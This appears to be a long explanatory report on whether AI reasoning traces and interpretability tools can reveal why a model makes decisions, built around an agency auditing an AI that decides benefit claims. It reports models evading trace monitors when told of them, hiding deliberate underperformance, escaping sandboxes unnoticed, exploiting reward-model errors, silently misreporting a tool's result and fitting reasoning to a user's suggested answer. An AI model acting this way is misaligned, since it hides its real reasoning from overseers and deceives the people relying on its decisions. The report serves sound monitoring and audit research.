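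2. Plant hints where they could really occur, such as a caseworker's note or an earlier refusal, some pointing to the right decision and some to the wrong one. Count the switches, subtract those expected by chance, and count the traces that give the hint as a reason.
3. Swap one fact at a time in 2,000 claims: surname, sex, nationality, quality of language, formality. Apply McNemar's test and read the traces of the flipped pairs.
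4. Take a sample of refusals, change the ground that each trace calls decisive, and see whether the decision changes.

Each swap in the third part takes 4,000 runs, or 0.4 per cent of the agency's monthly volume, so cost is not a major obstacle. Reading the traces takes longer. An AI judge can sort them, but two people should independently label about 100 to check the judge's accuracy. When Arcuschin and colleagues did this, their judge agreed with the human labels 84 per cent of the time. If the agency receives only summaries, the audit tests the summaries and not the raw traces.

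### What the results allow the auditor to say

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about reasoning traces should attach a "licensing statement". The statement names the property claimed and the kind of trace examined, and lists each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. One broken link rules out the conclusion. In their test with a misleading expert opinion, 73 per cent of the traces mentioned the expert, and a monitor correctly identified whether the opinion had swayed the model in all 22 cases. They concluded that a university could use the monitor to flag similar cases, but could not show students the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. A trace that mentions the expert may still misdescribe how the expert's opinion affected the answer.

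The agency's auditor could apply the same discipline to each result.

| Result | The auditor may say | The auditor may not say |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 40 answers that followed a hint leave it out | Traces often omit this kind of influence, so a clean trace cannot rule it out | The model concealed it on purpose, or all its traces are false |
| All 60 answers that followed a hint mention it | Silent influence from this hint, placed here, is probably below 5% | Traces would also reveal the influence of a surname |
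| Swapping surnames shifts refusals by 2 points, and few traces mention it | Surnames affect decisions, and the traces do not show it | A particular applicant lost her claim because of her surname |
| Swapping surnames in 2,000 claims gives 50 flips each way | Any average effect is probably below 1 point | Surnames never affect a decision |
| The model still refuses after the stated ground is gone | That ground was not necessary for the refusal | That ground had no influence |
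| Deleting a step leaves the decision unchanged | The decision did not depend on that sentence | The model did not use that consideration |

Even with the fourth result, an undetected effect of just under 1 percentage point could mean almost 1,000 wrongful refusals a month in a group of 100,000 applicants. Opposite effects can also cancel out in the average. If rerunning identical cases changes 40 of 2,000 decisions and swapping the surnames changes 100, the surname is probably changing some decisions in each direction, even though the average effect is zero.

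After a failed surname test, the agency would have to correct the model's instructions, have officials decide borderline claims, or suspend the model, and then run the 2,000 pairs again. In the meantime, it would have to base its explanations to applicants on reruns of the disputed claims, because it could not honestly draw them from the traces.

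## Checking that traces stay informative as models change

An audit is evidence only about the model version it tested. Suppose the welfare agency spends the spring checking its monitor and running surname tests, and the developer replaces the model in September. The new traces may look much like the old ones but reveal less. Taylor and his co-authors at AISI want developers to forecast such changes so that safety arguments do not "silently expire".

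### More reasoning without written steps

AISI tests how well models solve mathematics problems without written working. A model's score is the time a strong student would need for problems that the model solves half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that AISI's tests before the September release gave 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. In December, AISI published a higher figure of about 40 minutes.

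Much of this ability comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers track progress at this stage with perplexity, which depends on the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. At one in three, the perplexity is 3, so lower is better.

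OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle, by Pachocki and colleagues, examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect two proxies for monitorability: what a model can do without a trace, and how well it can control what its trace contains. Lower perplexity and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a trace. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers more evidence of the perplexity link and urges all leading developers to publish their figures, as OpenAI has done. Lowering perplexity is the main aim of pretraining, so a developer can make traces less necessary just by building a better model.

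In OpenAI's tests, Astra wrote shorter and less informative traces than Sol. OpenAI told Axios that it had not intended this (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). Monitorability mostly recovered when Astra reasoned at greater length. One exception was a test in which a patient's opinion could influence the model's health advice. Even Astra's longer traces revealed that influence less well than Sol's, but Astra's final answers revealed it more often. The agency should therefore give its monitor the refusal letter as well as the trace.

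The change matters most for the agency's complicated claims. Officials might have found the full income calculation for a household of five people with irregular earnings in an older model's trace, but a newer model might write only the total.

### Control over what the trace contains

Controllability is the rate at which a model follows instructions about its own trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. Researchers measure it because a model that can shape its trace on request might also be able to keep incriminating reasoning out of it.

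In March 2026, OpenAI published reassuring results in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. It tested 13 models, and the leading ones scored between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent. Models often wrote in their traces that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control declined with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning, which reduced it by a factor of more than ten in one small model trained on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

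OpenAI did not know why control was low or whether it would stay low, and it promised to report the measure for future models. Six months later, it reported that Astra had followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. AISI's test gave 93 per cent for Astra and 48 per cent for Sol. The two sets of figures cannot be compared directly because the score depends on the instructions and the length of the trace, but both rose steeply from Sol to Astra.

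The apparent effect of reinforcement learning has also changed. Guan and colleagues found in December 2025 that it did not materially reduce monitorability, and the March results suggested that it reduced control. But *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes Tomek Korbak of OpenAI as saying that control increased over the course of Astra's reinforcement learning. The November lifecycle study reports that both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. A finding about how training affects traces may therefore not hold for the next generation of models.

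Greater control over traces can make them less useful for monitoring. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only its traces caught every successful attack. When OpenAI also told the model that such a monitor was present, without asking it to avoid detection, the monitor caught substantially fewer. A monitor that also saw the model's actions still caught them all. OpenAI also instructed models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor reading Astra's traces caught less than 11 per cent of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100 per cent for Sol.

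These experiments show what Astra can do when told to, but they don't measure how often it does so unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When the model had to solve hard mathematics problems in secret while doing other work, a monitor with the full record always detected it. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely limited to misconduct that needs no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model can write down the innocent parts of a plan and leave out the rest, as in the agency's surname problem.

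凤凰网 reports that, in AISI's December findings, recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still have difficulty keeping it out over tens of thousands of words. Traces for benefit claims are usually short, so the agency can't rely much on this limit. 凤凰网 also reports that AISI tested only models explicitly instructed to leave content out, and gave no figure for how often this happens in ordinary use.

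### Pressure, compression and model-written text

Developers can make traces less informative by grading them during training. If a grader penalises a trace that mentions cheating, the model may learn to stop cheating or only to stop mentioning it. OpenAI's policy is not to grade traces during reinforcement learning, but it has disclosed that it accidentally graded some while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. Its analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that Anthropic has made a similar mistake.

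Pressure on traces can also be indirect. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other models and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says this blurs the boundary between what training grades and what it doesn't. An agency that runs a model with published weights can read the raw trace, but that trace may have been shaped by more of this pressure. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* describes developers who train models on long example traces before reinforcement learning, and who may train them separately to work with tools. Tests of a model's traces on examination questions may then tell an agency little about the traces it writes while querying an earnings database.

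Reasoning traces can also become harder to read without any intent to hide. AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than its predecessors, with more unclear phrases. A reader can generally still follow the reasoning, and more context would explain some of the phrases. AISI had preliminary evidence that the writing becomes less legible later in a task with many steps. Reasoning summaries, the only form of reasoning that most deployers receive, were a bigger problem because up to 80 per cent of them were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

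The lifecycle study's finding about model-generated data suggests how such changes might accumulate. If developers train each new model partly on text from earlier ones, a tendency to write tersely or to follow instructions about the trace could pass from one model to the next. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Text from earlier models may also describe how AI companies monitor their models, as *Astra is hard to monitor* points out.

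Training does not inevitably make traces less informative. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that the early stages of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could make traces more informative. The effect depended strongly on the training data, particularly on how diverse they were and whether they included practice in following instructions. Models that became better at reasoning did not necessarily become more transparent. The agency therefore cannot infer from a new model's better benchmark scores whether its traces are more or less revealing.

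### Reasoning in activations, and the dispute over Astra

A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, passes the text through its layers several times instead of once before it writes the next token. If it has 100 layers, 50 passes give 5,000 layers' worth of unwritten computation per token. The model would still write a trace but would depend on it less.

Just before Astra's release, the technology news site The Information reported that the model used this technique. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, because the investigation had relied heavily on traces. He added that the amount of unwritten reasoning appeared to be limited, and that he worried mainly about what would happen if developers scaled it up.

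Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Some critics found this reassuring. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the news very bad if true, but now described the increase in unwritten depth as minor. Neel Nanda, who researches interpretability at Google DeepMind, was not very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but feared that developers would keep adding loops.

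Pachocki stated a limit on the depth but did not confirm or deny that Astra uses loops, and OpenAI disputed The Information's report when Axios asked about it. Outsiders therefore know roughly how much unwritten computation OpenAI says the model performs, but they cannot check the figure. They also cannot repeat AISI's test of unwritten reasoning, because OpenAI does not let the public switch off Astra's reasoning. But the decline in monitorability is well established, since both OpenAI and AISI measured it or its components.

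The cause of the decline is still disputed. Korbak attributed it to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture or direct pressure on traces. *Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that intelligence explains all of it. The essay would have predicted from Astra's general ability that the model could manage 5- to 9-minute problems without written working, not 30-minute ones. It adds that nobody seems to have predicted so large a drop. The November study slightly weakens OpenAI's position because it found that some changes of architecture improve unwritten reasoning, but it does not show that architecture caused Astra's decline.

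If traces become less informative because of a change in architecture or training, a developer could reverse that change, but if intelligence alone is responsible, every more capable model will be harder to read. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) leaned towards the more pessimistic view and wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

### Whether actions can take over

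If traces reveal less, a monitor can still check what a model does. AISI tested this fallback by asking models to break out of simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The rate was 32 per cent for an unidentified newer model that AISI calls DERWENT.

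The 45 per cent excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed about 16 per cent of the time (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the public version would probably refuse more often. The monitor caught nearly every case in which escaping required the most complex actions. Monitoring actions therefore works best when the harm takes many visible steps, but a biased decision to refuse someone benefits may take none.

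AISI had expected a decline, but not always such a fast one. For *Loss of Oversight*, published in May, Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations, and identified more than 20 ways oversight could degrade. They judged traces to be the most informative source for monitoring at present, but under significant pressure. They considered methods that inspect a model's internals promising but too immature to compensate if traces became less informative. The experts disagreed on whether models that reason in activations would replace those that reason in text. By December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties they had tracked were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

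### Protecting traces during training

The simplest protection is to keep traces out of training rewards. *Loss of Oversight* recommends this for the most informative and fragile sources of evidence, so that they remain an independent check on whatever training rewarded. OpenAI's accidents show that a company needs software to enforce such a policy. The policy also doesn't address the other mechanisms, since a model can become better at unwritten reasoning even if no grader has access to its traces.

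Another approach is to train for informative traces. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a trace for how much it reveals about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another:

information in the trace = uncertainty about the output before reading it − uncertainty after reading it

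Suppose a model refuses half of a group of borderline claims. Before reading the trace, an official has 1 bit of uncertainty about the decision, the same as for a coin toss. If the trace lets the official predict the decision with 90 per cent confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the trace supplied about 0.53 bits of information. A trace that doesn't improve the official's prediction supplies no information about the decision.

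The researchers tried the method on three models whose traces they had deliberately made less informative by compressing them, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models whose traces had not been altered this way, training with the method helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the trace more relevant to the final answer. Because the method uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad reasoning, it does not directly teach a model to satisfy a monitor.

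However, a trace can predict an output perfectly without giving its cause. If the agency's model always cites income before refusing, an official can predict the refusal from the trace even when the applicant's surname decided the outcome. The method could therefore make traces more consistent with decisions without resolving the agency's main worry. It also rewards the trace, while *Loss of Oversight* favors keeping traces free of such pressure so that they can serve as independent evidence. A developer that adopts the method needs other evidence, such as tests with known causes, to check the result. The improvements were found in models damaged on purpose, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a model like Astra.

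A third safeguard is a limit on how far monitorability may fall. OpenAI has said it will not let monitorability fall below a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is well aligned, but it has not published that limit. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report monitorability, and that the EU's code of practice turns this request into a report to the European Commission's AI Office. The agency could ask its developer for the same figures before accepting a new version.

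### What to repeat at each update

The agency should agree with the developer on a period in which both versions are available, and run the same fictitious claims through each. It should keep its monitor unchanged meanwhile, because otherwise it could not tell whether the model or the monitor had caused a difference. The comparison has five parts:

1. Count reasoning tokens, empty traces and missing summaries on 1,000 ordinary claims.
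2. Create known errors, for example by supplying a namesake's earnings, and measure how many the monitor catches from the trace alone, from the rest of the record, and from both together. Measure false alarms on sound decisions too.
3. Repeat the hint and surname tests, and count how often the traces mention an influence that changed the decision.
4. Have officials read 50 traces from each version without knowing which is which, and state the ground of each decision.
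5. Obtain the developer's results for unwritten reasoning and controllability, with controllability compared at equal trace lengths.

In the second part, the new model has to make the errors itself and write its own traces, because feeding the monitor old faulty records would test only the monitor. The claims should also look real, because a model that recognises a test could in principle distort the result. When OpenAI told Astra to be less monitorable, a monitor did catch less of its cheating.

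Suppose the monitor caught 80 of 100 errors from the old model's traces and catches 65 of 100 from the new model's. A gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one comparison in 50, so the agency should act on it. A fall from 80 to 75 could easily be due to chance, and the agency would need about 1,100 errors from each version to reliably detect a real difference of that size. For rare but serious faults, it may have to act on weaker evidence.

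| Result after the update | Response |
|---|---|
| Traces are much shorter, but the monitor catches as many errors | Accept the update and double the random sample for three months |
| The monitor catches clearly fewer errors from traces, but as many from the rest of the record | Flag cases mainly on queries and documents, and read more unflagged refusals |
| Officials can no longer state the ground of many decisions | Ask for longer reasoning, and keep the old version if that fails |
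| The monitor catches no more errors with the trace than without it | Stop relying on traces to find errors |
| Surnames change decisions and the traces rarely mention them | Do not use traces to rule out bias or to explain refusals |

A drop in flags should also prompt more review. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, which it may well be, but a model whose traces reveal less could also produce fewer flags. If the agency's monthly flags fell from 5,080 to 2,500 after an update, its managers should check whether the monitor still catches the created errors before reassigning half the readers.

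Developers sometimes change a model without changing its product name, so the agency should also run 100 of the fictitious claims every month. It should repeat the comparison when it changes the model's instructions, reduces its reasoning effort or gives it a new tool, since each can affect what the model writes.

The agency should keep storing traces even after it stops relying on them to clear decisions, because a suspicious remark in a trace still gives an official reason to investigate. If the developer withdraws the old version before the new one has passed, the agency could let the new model grant claims but send refusals near the income limit to officials, who would decide them from the application and documents without the model's recommendation.

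## Inspecting the model's internal computations

The welfare agency's surname test may show that surnames change some decisions and that the traces seldom mention this effect. Finding out what happens inside the model in those cases requires inspecting its activations. Researchers have four main families of methods for this, listed from most to least ready for everyday use. All normally require access to the model's weights.

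| Method | What researchers must supply | Output | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled examples of one property | A score | Collecting the examples | Failing on unfamiliar kinds of text |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large body of unlabelled text | A list of active features | Training, then labelling features | A misleading label or a missing feature |
| Attribution graph | A simplified copy of the model and one prompt | A diagram of the steps towards one token | Training the copy, then expert time for each prompt | Missing steps |
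| Verbal readout | A second model trained to describe activations | Sentences | Training the second model | Invented details |

### Probes

A probe detects one property, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. To build one, researchers label texts that do and don't have the property, run them through the model, and save the activations at one layer, often near the middle. They then fit a weight for each number in the activation. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

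score = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*z*)

Here the *x*'s are the numbers in the activation, the *w*'s are the weights, and *b* is a constant. The probe flags the text if the score is above a chosen threshold. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the weights are 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2, *b* is −1, and the threshold is 0.6.

| Activation | Weighted sum | After adding *b* | Score | Result |
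|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.67 | Flagged |
| 0.5, 2.0, 0.25 | 0.4 − 1.0 + 0.3 = −0.3 | −1.3 | 0.21 | Not flagged |

Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that look for cyberattack requests in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read each prompt. Google has since put probes informed by this work into public versions of Gemini.

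| Detector | Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Improved probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The linear probe misses nearly every attack in a very long prompt because it averages over all the tokens. Suppose an attack takes up 200 tokens, each adding 5 to the sum, and the other tokens add nothing. In a prompt of 400 tokens, the average is 2.5. In one of 900,000 tokens, about the length of those in the test, it is about 0.001. The improved probe averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so a short attack still stands out. Training a probe directly on long prompts was also possible, but it was 22 times as expensive. The agency's records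 are much shorter, but averaging could still hide a brief sign of a mix-up in a trace of several thousand tokens.

A probe that takes little compute can also be used to select prompts for review by a model that takes more. When the 8 per cent of prompts with the least certain results from the improved probe were passed to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The disguised attacks, which a Gemini model had rewritten as part of a story, remained difficult for every detector.

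These results are the best evidence that an interpretability method can work at scale, but they concern harmful requests in users' prompts, which experts can label. It is harder to label decisions on benefit claims by whether a surname influenced them. The developer could train a probe on fictitious claims in which the model used a namesake's earnings, but the probe might learn only to detect that the database had returned two people. If the probe also wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of sound decisions, the agency's officials would have to read 7,000 false alarms a month.

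### Present in the activations or used in the decision

Suppose a probe can predict the likely national origin of an applicant's surname from the model's activations with 98 per cent accuracy. This would be unsurprising, because the surname is in the application and the model needs it to address the letter. The probe would do equally well on claims in which the surname made no difference to the decision. Many studies from 2016 to 2019 catalogued what probes could find in a model's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the mere presence of information.

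To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change its activations and observe the output. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a common procedure called activation patching. The model processes "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". The researchers then run the Paris sentence again, but replace the activation at one word and layer with the corresponding activation from the Rome sentence. If the answer changes from France to Italy, the information at that point affects the answer.

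The developer could do the same with two versions of a benefit claim. Suppose the model refuses the claim 70 per cent of the time with the applicant's surname and 40 per cent of the time with another. The developer then reruns the original claim many times, replacing the activations at the surname in one layer with those from the second version. If refusals fall to 45 per cent, the replaced activations account for most of the surname's effect:

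(70 − 45) ÷ (70 − 40) = 83 per cent

If refusals stay at 70 per cent, the decision does not depend on the surname at that point, even though a probe might still detect it there. This result should be interpreted carefully, because a patched run mixes activations that never occur together in normal use, and the model may have a second route to the same decision. Patching is most useful for locating an influence. The agency can establish that the influence exists just by swapping the surnames in the text, which doesn't require access to the weights.

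### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what its builders trained it to find. Researchers who don't know what to look for could try reading the activations number by number, but a single number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation down into a small number of features chosen from a very large set:

activation ≈ 2.1 × feature A + 0.9 × feature B + …

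Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations a model produces as it processes a large body of text, rewarding accurate reconstruction and penalising the use of many features at once. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model with published weights, Li, Guo and colleagues used a set of about 131,000 features per layer, 32 times the number of values in the activation.

The training produces features without names. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, a person or an AI model then looks at the texts in which a feature is most active and writes a label for what they have in common. That label may not fit other texts. For example, a feature labelled "fraud" based on news articles could respond to any mention of a bank transfer in benefit files.

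Some features are also poor units of analysis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes features that never activate, duplicate features, and concepts that split across several features or disappear into another one. Retraining an autoencoder from a different random start can produce a different set of features. Applying a trained autoencoder takes little compute, but tools of this kind "don't speak for themselves", as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges, and interpreting their output takes expertise.

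Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic assessed it using a sparse autoencoder that covered one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the assessment's methods, lists features with labels such as "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". When a label appears, it means only that the model's activation resembled those from texts that someone had summed up in those words. An official who saw the last of these labels beside a refusal might wrongly take it for a confession.

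The features can also miss the concept that matters most. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Its training data included a fictional study that listed such errors, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), AI agents investigated this model with various tools. Using a sparse autoencoder trained on general text, the agents found features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. The autoencoder did not reliably help them discover why the model behaved as it did.

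### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph estimates how a model's active features lead to a particular output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers build one. They first train a replacement for the parts of the model that process one token at a time. The replacement does the same work using features that people can label. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest replacement had 30 million features.

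The researchers then choose a prompt and one token of the response, and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later ones:

contribution = strength of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

A "Texas" feature with a strength of 2 contributes 1.2 to a "say Austin" feature if the connection between them has a weight of 0.6. A short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the least important ones. This typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and about 80 per cent of the explained behaviour. The graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers group related features by hand, then suppress or swap these groups in the original model to check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

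This last check is essential because the replacement only approximates the model. In a small test model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers add a correction that makes the outputs match, but the two could still reach the same output in different ways. The graphs also leave out why the model moved information from one token to another. In a benefit claim, that could be what matters, such as why the model took the income from a caseworker's note and not from the payslip.

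Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to find two paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path approximates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activating a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

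The graph for the longer conversation, in which the model described carrying the 1, contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but developed its own method of adding through training to produce right answers.

Researchers tested part of this account on a citation to volume 36 of a journal. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36. The model predicted 1995, using the same feature for adding 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature therefore affected the last digit, even in a text that did not look like arithmetic.

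In the second case, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. It had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it cannot easily compute that cosine without a calculator. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote down 0.8 for the cosine, then multiplied by 5 to get 4. This looks like a calculation that happened to confirm the user's answer. According to the graph, the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5, the number it was about to multiply by.

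Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model's response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. In a comparison problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model actually computing the root of 64, and the suggested answer did not affect the result. The agency's model could similarly work backwards from a caseworker's note that called a claim "probably over the limit" if the payslips were hard to read. It might settle on an income figure that supported the note, and an official reading the trace would find a tidy calculation.

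Graphs can also show how much a feature contributes to an answer. In the model that Anthropic trained to exploit reward models, features for reward-model errors were active in every conversation tested, but they contributed only weakly when the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient. Stronger paths led from ordinary cooking features to "chocolate", perhaps because training had made the recommendation automatic. Suppressing the weak path still changed the answer to "vegetables". Similarly, a surname could contribute little to the decision on a borderline claim and still change the outcome.

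Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's computation. In the cosine case, they also had a clear idea beforehand of what they might find. The agency should expect a lower success rate, since its records run to thousands of tokens and the decision may depend on many of them.

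A graph that reveals nothing suspicious is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that the surname influenced a refusal, and that a graph would reveal such an influence a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean graph, the chance is still about 16 per cent:

(0.20 × 0.75) ÷ (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) = 0.158

### Describing activations in words

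Officials could use interpretability more easily if they could ask a question and get an answer in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called activation oracles, that take another model's activations and a question as input and write an answer. In one demonstration, the researchers had trained a model to help a user guess a secret word without saying it, and the oracle named the word from that model's activations.

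Oracles often give wrong answers confidently. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that an oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6 per cent of the time. The paper then tested a filter that asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. The filter kept answers to 19.4 per cent of the questions, and 94.3 per cent of those answers were right. This makes the remaining answers much more reliable, but it reduces the number of correct answers per 100 questions from about 47 to 18.

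An oracle can give a right answer that doesn't come from the model's internal reasoning, because it can sometimes reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and guess from that, as any reader of the text could. The question can also suggest an answer. If an official asked whether the surname had affected a refusal, the oracle might produce a plausible story about surnames. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes of wording shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10 per cent. For a single well-defined property, a probe may be the better choice. Bauer and colleagues could not get oracles to beat linear probes consistently on narrow tasks, even after training the oracles on those tasks.

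Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a method that needs no question, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models. One receives an activation and writes a description of up to a few hundred words. The other receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards both for a close match, which researchers measure as the share of variance explained:

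share explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives an error of 0.15, the share explained is 0.70. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training rewards text that helps to rebuild the activation, whether or not the text is true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked descriptions from the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims contradicted the text the model had been processing or had no support in it. One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. In a benefits case, a description like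 that could falsely show the mix-up of names that officials were looking for.

These percentages probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the model itself. Lek and colleagues compared claims only with the source text, so a correct statement about a plan the model had not written down would count as unsupported. The descriptions also carried enough information for an AI judge that saw nothing else to answer 79 to 86 per cent of classification questions about the source texts, such as their topic or sentiment. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found that the rate stayed roughly constant. Either way, a better reconstruction score does not make an individual statement more trustworthy.

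Verbal readouts therefore need checking, much as reasoning traces do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes in the descriptions were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They also tested descriptions by editing them. When the model was about to rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

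Descriptions written by another company's model could be less accurate, although the agency might prefer them as more independent. Li, Guo and colleagues trained several models to describe the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and scored how well each description predicted where in a text the described pattern would appear. A copy of Llama scored 50 out of 100, and Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another developer, scored 21.

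### How developers use these methods to assess models

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native speaker of that language, often well before the conversation contained any plausible clue of this. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training examples and found some that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language. This discovery is persuasive because it holds even if the descriptions were wrong in some details.

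In another test, closer to the agency's work, the researchers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different answer. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it received the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for the model's own answer had outweighed those for the tool's.

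The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not planned to deceive. Their interpretation is reasonable, but the descriptions cannot confirm it. The agency's model might similarly ignore a database reply and use an income it had estimated from the application. An official could spot the conflict in the ordinary record, and the developer could use the model's internals to investigate why it happened.

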